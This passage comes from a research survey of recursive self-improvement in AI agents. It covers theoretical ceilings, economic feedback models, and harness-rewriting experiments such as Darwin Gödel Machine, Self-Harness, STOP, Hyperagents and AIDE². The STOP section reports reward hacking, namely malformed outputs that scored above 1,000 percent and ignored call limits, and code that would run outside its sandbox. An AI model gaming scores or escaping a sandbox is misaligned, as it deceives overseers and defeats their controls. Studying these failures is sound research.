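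Running more copies of the model is another way to use a larger budget. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that, on a single problem, picking the best of several agents' answers reaches the best agent's highest attainable score sooner but cannot exceed it. Across a set of problems, though, picking the best answer to each can beat every individual agent if the agents fail on different problems. In the paper's tests, 30 agents from one model family often failed on the same tasks, with a majority failing on 23 of 55.

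The same tests show shrinking gains. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each had four rounds to fix 55 real software bugs. After the first attempt, Sonnet's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029, and Haiku's from 0.097 to 0.036 and 0.033. The theorem predicts this pattern, but it is weak evidence for a ceiling. The loop stopped work on a bug once it was fixed, so later rounds had fewer and harder bugs left to fix. The agents also revised their answers, not their harness. Before AI tools existed, human programmers showed a similar decline in how much code they changed from one commit to the next. The researchers propose an experiment that would separate these explanations but have not run it.

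The choice of model made a larger difference than the feedback. Sonnet passed all the tests on 71 to 75 percent of the bugs, depending on the feedback it received, and Haiku on 29 to 38 percent. This is consistent with the idea that better weights allow better results, but both models ran in the same fixed harness, not in the best harness each could build.

A growing set of reachable changes can also make an agent's learning less reliable. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a program that fits curves to data and allows itself a more complicated curve whenever the fit improves. With no limit on complexity, it can eventually fit any finite sample, including the noise, so success on the sample no longer guarantees success on new cases. They prove that a guarantee covering every possible distribution of data survives self-modification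 only if the full set of predictors the agent can reach has limited capacity, which is roughly the number of examples the set could fit whatever the right answers were. Large neural networks often do well on new cases without such a guarantee, so losing it does not mean that learning fails. But their proposed safeguard includes a cap on capacity, and a fixed cap would restrict the open-ended growth that sustained gains seem to need.

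M2 also excludes harnesses that can start a training run and install the resulting weights, since W is then no longer frozen and the ceiling can move. Weng expects the harness route to lead to such training, with agents in mature harnesses doing the research that improves models. The ceiling would count against that prediction only if agents reached it before they could do useful research.

### When feedback outruns diminishing returns

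Cunningham and colleagues use an economic model of innovation to study whether, once AI models can change, each improvement makes the next one come faster. The main quantity in their model is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train an AI model of the same ability.

The model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. Let *s* be the direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on the rate of new discoveries. It is low when past success has used up the easy ideas. Let *c* be the effect of efficiency on AI capabilities, and *r* the effect of capabilities on the rate of discovery. With computing power and human labour held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

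*s* + *r* × *c* > 1

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured relative to what already exists. If efficiency is 1 percent higher, discoveries must come more than 1 percent faster for the growth rate to rise. If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, AI still speeds up research, but diminishing returns outweigh this speedup and the growth rate falls. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that *s* alone is well below 1, so the feedback through AI has to make up the difference.

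Cunningham and colleagues estimate that crossing the threshold would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when measured speedups from AI were close to zero. Anthropic's staff later reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold speedup over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the required 15 percent. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which makes the shortfall larger, but the gain per point appears to be rising. In their note on this work, the METR researchers would not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

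More optimistic results mostly assume more automation. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second feedback loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. The 9 percent estimate is for research that people still largely direct, so it does not contradict either result.

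None of these models has a separate term for the harness, but Cunningham and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which AI improves only one part of the process. If training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of computation, and AI improves one step until it needs almost no computation, total efficiency only doubles. Progress then stalls unless AI can also improve the other step. They call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as in drawing more ability out of an existing model, which is largely harness work. There is therefore reason to expect that gains from harness work will come early and then run out.

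### The time it takes to retrain

How fast gains compound also depends on how long each round takes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. An outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. In Burtsev's model, AI progress amplifies itself if a number R is above 1, where

R = χ × *a* / σ

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. More money or computing power can speed up research without changing R, so fast progress alone is not a sign of self-amplification.

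However fast the research is, the effect of an advance can grow by at most a factor of R per development cycle. If R is 1.5, that limits growth to 2.25-fold a year with a six-month cycle and about 130-fold with a one-month cycle. An agent can edit and test its harness in hours or days, while a new model takes months, so improvement through the harness is much faster if its R is above 1. But Burtsev also shows that R falls toward zero as research nears the limit of a given approach, and a frozen model may reach that limit early.

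In Burtsev's model, several research groups can pass the threshold together when none would alone. If each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.5 from the other's, the combined R is 1.2. Burtsev applies this result only to separate organizations, but something similar could happen inside one company if better harnesses speed up training research and better models write better harnesses.

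Retraining is the main delay on the successor route. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, examines whether retraining could stop an acceleration after AI has fully automated AI research. It estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, developers need a sixth doubling, which they use to train an equally good model in half the time. Progress still accelerates but takes about 20 percent longer to do so. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, developers need two, and the delay matters much more. These estimates assume that developers can shorten training by spreading it over enough chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also includes a version in which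 some progress goes into shortening training, and reaches the same broad conclusions.

Retraining causes a longer delay if automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. In a simple simulation that starts with a 100-day training run, software capability reaches infinity (a stand-in for some real limit) after about 16 months with retraining and 5 months without it. Starting with a 30-day run shortens the time with retraining to 10 months. Part of the gap between the versions with and without retraining arises because the first uses half its computing power for retraining, while the second uses all of it for research.

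Forethought thinks the version without retraining suits better prompts, better tool use and cheaper ways of running models, and perhaps fine-tuning. That version therefore describes the harness route and possibly part of the weights route, since a model can make small changes to its own weights without retraining from scratch. But the five-month figure is a poor forecast for either route because the simulation has no ceiling. It assumes that better prompts and tools can keep raising a model's abilities without limit, which contradicts M2.

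Such a ceiling limits how far harness changes can improve an agent, but it doesn't show whether self-improvement starts with the harness or the weights. In the example with ceilings of 0.80 and 0.95, the agent closed three quarters of its first gap before its weights changed, but only because the example put harness changes first. The same theorems would hold for an agent that started with the new weights. The order depends on how soon each route produces a change that makes the next change better. Only experiments can determine this, because the gain from each change is an assumption in the theorems and the strength of feedback is an input to the economic models.

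## Experiments that rewrite the harness around a frozen model

Experiments that change the harness compare an agent's scores before and after the changes, and the scores nearly always rise. This alone is weak evidence of improvement, because the search keeps whichever harness scored best on a particular set of tasks, and it may have done so by luck or by fitting the quirks of those tasks. Scores on held-out tasks, which weren't used to choose the harness, are more informative. On held-out tasks, several well-known gains shrink and one disappears.

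### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that edits its own source code. A fixed program around the agent decides which version makes the next edit. The researchers kept the first agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. That agent had a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one that ran shell commands and one that could view or overwrite only whole files.

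Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any of them.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and describes one feature that it should add to itself.
3. The parent receives this description as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
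4. The program tests the new agent on 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code, and then on 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agents go on to a 200-task test.
5. If the new agent compiles and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The last step matters because a bad version can lead to a good one. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

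A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks. The score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The changes behind these gains were fairly mundane. The agent gave itself a way to view selected lines of a file and replace a particular string. It also began attempting a task several times and having a model pick the best attempt, which uses more computation per task.

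The Polyglot gain was larger on the 50 tasks that guided the search, where the score rose 24 points, from 14.0 to 38.0 percent. The 16.5-point rise is for the full benchmark, which includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on the remaining tasks must have been smaller than 16.5 points.

The best evidence that the changes were useful elsewhere comes from moving agents between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that had evolved there. The agent that evolved on Polyglot made only a small gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0 to 24.5 percent. A newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 19.0 percent in the original harness and 59.5 percent in the one evolved on SWE-bench. These changes may have transferred so well because a decent file editor would help almost any model with almost any codebase.

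The researchers also tested the system without each of two parts. In one version, the first agent made every edit in place of the improved agents, and scores rose early and then levelled off. The other version had no archive and built each round on the latest working agent, so one poor edit made all later progress harder. Both versions did worse than the full system on both benchmarks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now a very old model, and a harness search might have less to fix around a newer agent. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) reran the Darwin Gödel Machine as a baseline for their own method. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another bug-fixing benchmark, the search started from a much higher score than in the original experiment and still raised it, from 60.0 to 86.7 percent.

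### Meta-Harness and Self-Harness

The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself. In *Meta-Harness*, from March 2026, a coding agent instead studies earlier runs and writes new harnesses for another model. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) points out that an outside frontier model, such as the one in Claude Code, writes these harnesses. The agent sees the code, scores and run records of every earlier candidate.

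The search keeps a Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on every measure. If the measures are accuracy and cost, an accurate but expensive harness and a cheaper, slightly less accurate one can both survive. *HERO* (2026) describes a typical run, in which GPT-5 wrote three candidates per round for 4 to 11 rounds, and the original harness stayed in place if none of them beat it.

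Meta-Harness uses an agent to improve a target's harness, work that engineers used to do. The agent itself stays the same, however good the harness becomes.

In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), the model that did the tasks also proposed edits to the harness it was running in, without an outside helper. The three models tested were MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5. The starting harness was again minimal, with a short prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands.

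The first stage is failure mining. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system labels each failed run with what the grader rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed to that, and which general habit was at fault. Two runs go into the same group only if all three labels match. Two agents may both run out of time, but one that kept repeating a broken command needs a different fix from one that was waiting for a large download. The model receives evidence from the largest and most fixable groups first.

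Next, the model proposes several different edits. It receives the groups of failures, the parts of the harness it may change, examples of behaviour that already works, and a summary of earlier attempts. Each edit must address one failure pattern and change only what that requires. The model can edit only a single file that defines the harness, and it cannot change the grader or its own weights.

The last stage is regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The tasks come in two sets. The model sees evidence from its failures on the first set and never sees anything from the second. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in the number of passes on the two sets. The system accepts an edit only if

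Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0

It runs every task twice to reduce the effect of luck. If several edits pass in one round, it merges them, and the next round starts from the merged harness.

One of the edits for MiniMax M2.5 addressed the model's recurring problem with missing output files. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, the agent must count the tokens in a dataset and write the answer to a file. The original agent explored the dataset for a long time and stopped without writing the file. The opening instruction in its harness was to inspect the workspace and look for the smallest relevant thing to edit. The model proposed a new opening instruction, to identify the required output, "create an initial version of that artifact as early as possible", and then improve it. The edit passed the regression tests. With the final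 harness, the agent found the right part of the dataset, computed the count, wrote the file and read it back to check.

The final harness for this model contained two other edits. One corrected the label the agent used for images, and after 50 tool messages the other inserted a warning that the agent seemed to be stuck. The other models needed different fixes. Qwen got a rule against rerunning a failed command unchanged, and GLM-5 got instructions for keeping newly installed tools available across shell sessions.

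On the second set of Terminal-Bench tasks, the pass rate rose from 40.5 to 61.9 percent with MiniMax, from 23.8 to 38.1 percent with Qwen, and from 42.9 to 57.1 percent with GLM-5. Zhang and colleagues call these tasks held-out because the model never saw them, but the tasks helped to choose the harness. Every edit had to do at least as well on them as the harness it replaced. This rule makes a final score below the starting score very unlikely, and it makes edits that score well by chance more likely to be kept. All nine combinations of model and benchmark improved on both sets of tasks, but the rule makes that result less impressive.

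The samples are also small. The percentages are consistent with 21 tasks run twice each. If so, MiniMax went from 17 passes in 42 attempts to 26, and the other two models each gained six passes. The gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

The largest gain came on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated versions of apps such as Venmo and Spotify. GLM-5's score rose from 44.4 to 85.0 percent over both sets of tasks, mostly because of two rules. The first was to read every page of a list before changing anything. The second was to distinguish tasks that require an action from tasks that ask a question, because the agent had been adding answers nobody had asked for. The first rule would be useful almost anywhere. The second partly reflects how AppWorld grades its tasks, and an agent could gain many points from it without becoming much more capable.

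### Whether the gains carry over

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tested how well a harness improved on one set of tasks works on others. They used Meta-Harness and three similar methods to improve a harness for Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 legal tasks. They then ran the resulting harnesses, unchanged, on 40 other tasks from the same benchmark and on three benchmarks of other professional work.

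They also designed a method, Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement (RRSI), that restrains the search. Each candidate harness may combine only a limited number of edits, and the limit tightens as the search goes on. The model that proposes edits receives a record of ideas that have already failed. Another model checks each candidate before testing and rejects any that mention the names or answers of particular tasks. The researchers also ran the unchanged harness repeatedly to measure how much its score varied by chance. A candidate can't replace the current harness if it scores below the best result so far by more than that amount. The method also considers deleting components that stop producing gains.

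There is also a rule about cost. If a candidate raises the score by ΔS, more than chance would explain, its proportional increase in tokens, ΔC, must satisfy

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS

where β₀ is the increase allowed for a negligible gain and β₁ sets how much more the search may pay for a larger one.

| Harness | Tasks used in the search | Other tasks, same benchmark | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
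| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| RRSI without its restraints | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Meta-Harness did best on the tasks used in the search and kept much of its gain on other tasks from the same benchmark, but it gained only about one point on different benchmarks. The three other earlier methods averaged between 38.0 and 39.7 on those benchmarks, no better than the harness they started from. RRSI gained the least on the search tasks but the most on the different benchmarks.

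The middle column shows that the harnesses also helped with new legal tasks from the same source, so they contained more than memorized answers. They reflected something about that source, such as what its graders reward, but little of it was useful for other kinds of work. A held-out set from the same benchmark would not have revealed the problem. *HarnessCompass* (2026), a paper on another method, also lists overfitting to the search tasks among the main limits of harness search, along with poor feedback and edits that interfere with one another.

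Even with RRSI, much of the coding gain did not carry over to another benchmark. Its largest gain was 14.1 points, with Gemini 3.5 Flash on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks used in the search, but the same harness gained only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains were 6.0 and 1.8 points. Points on different benchmarks aren't quite comparable, because a model that already scores 77 percent has less room to improve, but the gap remains when gains are measured as a share of failures. The Gemini harness removed about 40 percent of failures on Terminal-Bench and 9 percent on SWE-bench. RRSI's largest gain on any benchmark outside the search was 4.7 points, on JobBench, one of the three in the table's last column.

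Some of these gains come from extra computation. On the legal tasks, the starting harness used 1.56 million tokens per attempt, RRSI used 2.42 million, and the search without restraints used 3.80 million. The agent may well have done better with the starting harness too if it had been given more than one attempt at each task.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared rewriting the harness with making repeated attempts in the original one. They used one published method of harness search, with the component that looked up ready-made harnesses for the benchmark turned off, and gave each approach five rounds or attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The scores are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. When the agents had no access to the tests, a single attempt in the original harness solved 68.2 percent of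 tasks. Letting the model choose the best of five attempts raised this to 72.3 percent, while the rewritten harness scored 67.4 percent.

When the tests were available, choosing any attempt that passed scored 82.0 percent, compared with 69.7 percent for one attempt in the improved harness. This second comparison somewhat understates the value of the harness, because it assumes a test for every task. Most real tasks don't come with one, and a better harness would still be useful there.

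However, the harness did no better on new tasks. Wang and colleagues divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among the harnesses it produced, and 34 held out from both. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2 percent both before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

This is hard to reconcile with the gains of 14 to 21 points in the Self-Harness experiment, which used an earlier version of the same benchmark and a similarly bare starting harness. One possible explanation is that the Self-Harness gains came partly from using the second set of tasks to decide which edits to accept. Another is that the models were weaker and made more of the mistakes that a harness can fix. MiniMax, Qwen and GLM-5 started with overall pass rates between 18 and 46 percent, while Wang and colleagues' models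 started between 57 and 76 percent on the full benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a basic prompt may be enough for most of the tasks that strong models can solve on Terminal-Bench, in which case the remaining failures come from the model. Running Self-Harness with a third set of tasks, kept aside until the end, would help to explain the difference.

Harness changes did much better in unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Wang and colleagues started from a strong harness and let the agent write itself notes, skills and tools while it played. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score over 25 games was 77.5, against 43.3 for an agent that could only revise its play within the same number of actions. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. The agents wrote tools to compare successive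 frames and mark routes. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra went from 11.8 to a perfect 100. The gains were smaller, around 4 to 6 points, on a set of longer simulation and strategy games.

These are better conditions for a harness than Terminal-Bench offers, because the agents had plenty of room to improve and got detailed feedback as they worked. But each harness was made for a single game, and the experiment did not test whether the agents' tools would help in later games.

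### The cost of checking

*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measures what it calls the "tax", the number of tokens agents use to find and test harness edits, as opposed to doing their tasks. Zhang, Li and Wang gave agents a series of tasks in a fixed order, 105 on software repositories and 89 on the command line, and scored each task before it could influence the harness.

For Meta-Harness, RRSI and EvoSkill (a method that searches for reusable skills), the tax was larger than the cost of the tasks themselves in every setting. Checking changes accounted for 74.8 percent of the tax for Meta-Harness, 78.1 percent for EvoSkill and 93.6 percent for RRSI, far more than thinking of changes and writing them down. More than half of Meta-Harness's tax went to candidates that the agent never used in a later task.

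The researchers compared these methods with a very simple one. After every four tasks, the model looked at its failures and revised a single note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it read at the start of later tasks. Nobody tested the note before the model used it. Averaged over two models and both series of tasks, the agent with the note scored 4.7 points higher than an agent that learned nothing, and used 3.6 percent more tokens. By the same average, Meta-Harness gained 2.6 points, EvoSkill 0.9 and RRSI 0.5. The agent with the note used 66 to 71 percent fewer tokens than these methods.

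The comparison puts the methods that use the most tokens at a disadvantage in two ways. They could test each candidate on only two to four recent tasks, far fewer than in the original experiments, so the tests were probably a poor guide to which candidates were better. The series of tasks were also short, whereas a company that runs an agent millions of times can spread the cost of finding a good harness over all those runs. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the command-line tasks, for example, Meta-Harness used about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than the agent with the note, at nearly the same accuracy, but had used 578 million tokens on improvement. If the search had stopped there and the saving had lasted, it would have offset those tokens after about 1,700 tasks.

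Another way to cut the cost is to skip testing candidates on tasks. ELITE, the method that Ren and colleagues compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine, has a model propose several improvements to the same agent and write each one as a separate program. Simple automatic checks remove programs that don't run or that lack essential functions. The model then reads the remaining programs, selects ideas that fit together, and writes a new agent that combines them. If the new agent passes a stricter set of checks, it replaces the old one.

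ELITE raised the score on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0 to 85.6 percent, almost as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's 86.7, in about one ninth of the time. Since no task result influenced the choice of changes, this is a held-out gain of more than 25 points, by far the largest here for a reusable harness. It suggests that the model could already identify what a good coding agent needs and write most of it without feedback. That would also explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine's longer search added so little. The automatic checks still mattered, since performance collapsed when the researchers removed them.

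If agents improve mainly by writing down knowledge about agents that their model already contains, rewriting the harness should bring easy gains early on, but these should run out unless a new model contains more of that knowledge.

### Better scores and better improvers

None of these scores directly shows that an agent has become better at improving itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* treats higher coding scores as a sign that it has, and calls this a key assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a better file editor, which makes any later edit easier. It is less convincing for a rule to try fixing a bug several times, and it doesn't apply to a rule to read every page of a list of Venmo payments. Designing a good change to an agent also requires working out why the agent fails, which a bug-fixing benchmark hardly measures.

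The assumption gets some support from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the first agent made every edit. That version levelled off early, while the full system, whose improved agents made the edits, kept improving. However, the first agent could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file, so the full system may have benefited mostly from replacing one bad tool. That replacement would make all later edits easier, but it need not lead to another improvement.

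The other experiments provide even less evidence on this point. In Meta-Harness, the system that writes the harness never changes. Self-Harness allows for recursion, because the model proposes edits from within its latest harness, but the reported results are task pass rates, which do not compare the quality of early and late proposals. Newer benchmarks test how well a model can build a harness from a minimal starting point and then revise it. This is closer to the skill in question, but a model can do it well without getting better at it.

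A more direct test would give an early and a late version of the same agent the same harness to improve and the same budget, then compare the results. Experiments with two other systems, AIDE² and Hyperagents, come closer to this test because the improver itself can change.

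## Experiments that test whether the improver itself gets better

### A program that rewrites itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, made an early comparison between an improver and its own later versions. Their first improver was a short program that tries to improve another program by asking a language model for several new versions, scoring each, and returning the best. Because the improver is also a program, they could give it its own code to improve.

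For that, the improver's code needs a score. Write *s* for a starting solution to a task, *u* for the function that scores solutions, and *L* for the language model, which stays frozen. An improver *I* returns the new solution *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*). Its average utility over a set *D* of tasks is

û(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)), summed over the tasks (*u*, *s*) in *D*

In other words, an improver is as good as the solutions it produces. In round *t*, the previous improver receives its own code as the starting solution and û as the scoring function:

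*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(û, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

The program that makes the change is also the program that changes, so the loop is recursive in the strict sense.

The main task was to use labeled ten-bit strings to predict the labels of new ones. Each label shows whether the same hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones, but some of the given labels are wrong. With GPT-4, average scores on new instances of this task rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 had no access to the task while it rewrote the improver, so it couldn't tailor the improver to that task. It proposed general search methods, such as keeping a short list of the best attempts and building on each.

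One of the better improvers after four rounds also beat the original on five other tasks. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, its solutions scored 75.1 percent, compared with 21.2 percent for those of the original. On an assignment problem, the score rose only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent.

GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open-weight model, made the improver worse on average. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3 percent. GPT-3.5's ideas were mostly reasonable, but it often implemented them badly. Some of its improvers made small random edits to whatever program they received, which did little harm to a short solution but broke the improver's longer code. In other runs, the loop ended up with an improver that returned its input unchanged, which stopped further progress. Mixtral's changes were mostly small and harmless, so its scores fell more slowly than GPT-3.5's.

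The loop and the first improver were the same for all three models, so the difference came from the weights. If a model's typical rewrite does more harm than good, repeating the process makes the improver worse. The starting scores didn't predict which model could improve the improver. The original improver scored 65 percent with GPT-3.5 but only 61 percent with GPT-4, because GPT-4 tended to write ambitious solutions that ran out of time. Current models write much better code than any of these three and would probably pass this test, but harder kinds of improvement may need a stronger model.

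Zelikman and colleagues don't call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the model never changes. They also point out that û measures how well an improver handles other tasks, and an improver can get better at those tasks without getting better at improving itself.

STOP also produced some reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Some programs returned their predictions in an unexpected shape, and the scoring code computed an accuracy above 1,000 percent. When nothing enforced the limits on model calls, programs that ignored them scored better, so the improver kept those programs. In 10,000 separate attempts to improve the original improver, GPT-4 wrote code that would run outside its sandbox 0.42 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 0.12 percent of the time.

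### Choosing which agent makes the next edit

Later systems mostly let the agent that does the tasks also do the editing. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) reports that an agent raised its score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified from 17 to 53 percent by editing its own code. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the agent with the best benchmark results so far makes each edit. This relies on the same assumption as *Darwin Gödel Machine*, that an agent that fixes more bugs is also better at editing agents.

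*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects figures comparing the full Darwin Gödel Machine with a version in which the first agent made every edit. In the full system, 51.3 percent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent in the other version. This difference supports the assumption better than the gap in final scores on SWE-bench Verified (50 against 39 percent), because it concerns the quality of the edits.

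But an agent's score on a bug-fixing benchmark is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, according to *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, ICLR 2026). The paper proposes judging an agent by its clade metaproductivity (CMP), which combines the benchmark scores of its descendants. "Clade" is a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

Suppose agent A solves 50 percent of tasks and its descendants average 48 percent, while agent B solves 40 percent and its descendants average 55 percent. A search guided by benchmark scores would keep editing A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates CMP as it searches, would favour B. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a search that knew every agent's true CMP could do what Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. A real search can only estimate CMP, because most of the descendants don't exist yet.

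In their experiments, the method beat earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot and took less time. Its best agent also beat SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, on SWE-bench Lite when both used GPT-5-mini. But in a later experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) cite in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, the method was a baseline, and the harness it evolved lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, which the search had not used.

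CMP is useful for choosing a parent, but a high value doesn't prove that an agent is a good improver. Descendants inherit their ancestor's tools, so a family of agents may do well because it started with good code, even if its members are not very good at improving it.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a procedure that people wrote for coding agents to turn test results into instructions for what the agent should change. No agent can edit this procedure. Outside coding, an agent may also score better on its tasks without making better edits to itself.

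*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hyperagent as a single program with two parts. One part does the tasks, and the other, the improver, can rewrite the whole program, including its own code. The improver receives the code, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left. The underlying models are frozen, and the agents cannot change the rules for choosing parent versions and testing new ones.

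On the Polyglot coding benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, a gain about as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Zhang and colleagues then ran the system for 100 rounds on two other kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a machine-learning paper. In robotics, it writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on making the robot walk, and the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median test scores over five runs.

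| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the first improver throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Letting the improver change made a statistically significant difference on both tasks. The hyperagents did not do significantly better than a Darwin Gödel Machine that researchers had adapted to each task, so the editable improver replaced that human work but did not clearly produce better results.

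The starting scores of zero make the gains look larger than they are. The starting agent scored 0 on paper review because it didn't put its answers in the required format, and it could have scored higher by guessing in that format. An existing human-designed reviewer agent scores 0.630, which is a fairer comparison for the hyperagents' 0.710.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the improver directly, on a task that the hyperagents had never worked on, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They froze each improver, gave it 50 rounds to produce better task agents, and calculated

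improvement@50 = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent

The experiment used separate validation data to decide which new agent was best. The original improver had a median of 0, compared with 0.630 for improvers that had evolved on paper review and robotics.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng do not consider this a clean comparison, because each evolved improver was tested with its evolved task agent, and either could have produced the gain. They finished collecting papers in October 2026, before a new version of *Hyperagents*, dated 3 November, tested the two parts separately. The evolved improver with the original task agent gained 0.620, almost as much as both parts together. The evolved task agent with the original improver gained 0.100, though results varied widely between runs.

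This is probably the clearest evidence on the harness route that a system has improved its own improver. The evolved improvers had written themselves tools for tracking scores across versions and a memory for lessons. According to one memory entry, version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, version 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine their strengths. Both the tools and the memory would help with almost any task, which explains why the gain carried over.

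The gain may be mostly a head start, though. When Zhang and colleagues let the improvers keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds on mathematics grading, hyperagents with evolved improvers reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 0.640 was also barely above the 0.630 that the frozen improvers had reached in 50 rounds. There may have been little left to gain, since a specialized human-built grader scores 0.670 and the system could raise that only to 0.700. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

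### AIDE²

Improving AI research agents is closer to what recursive self-improvement would require than reviewing papers or grading mathematics. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system for improving such agents built at the company Weco AI.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a task, some existing code and a public score to raise. It edits and runs the code until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, which covers both the model and the computing. It then submits one solution, and the system scores that solution on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score:

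*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) × Σ *r*(*x*ₜ), summed over the *T* tasks

Here *x*ₜ is the solution that agent *a* submits for task *t*, and *r* is its private score. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best one so far. The system keeps the rewrite only if its grade is higher.

The fixed budget prevents a research agent from improving its grade just by using more computation, as many evolved harnesses do. The private data makes it harder to succeed by overfitting to the public score. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score. The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, algorithms for hard optimization problems, and harness engineering. Harness engineering is much like the outer loop's own work, so the grade partly measures the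 skill an improver needs.

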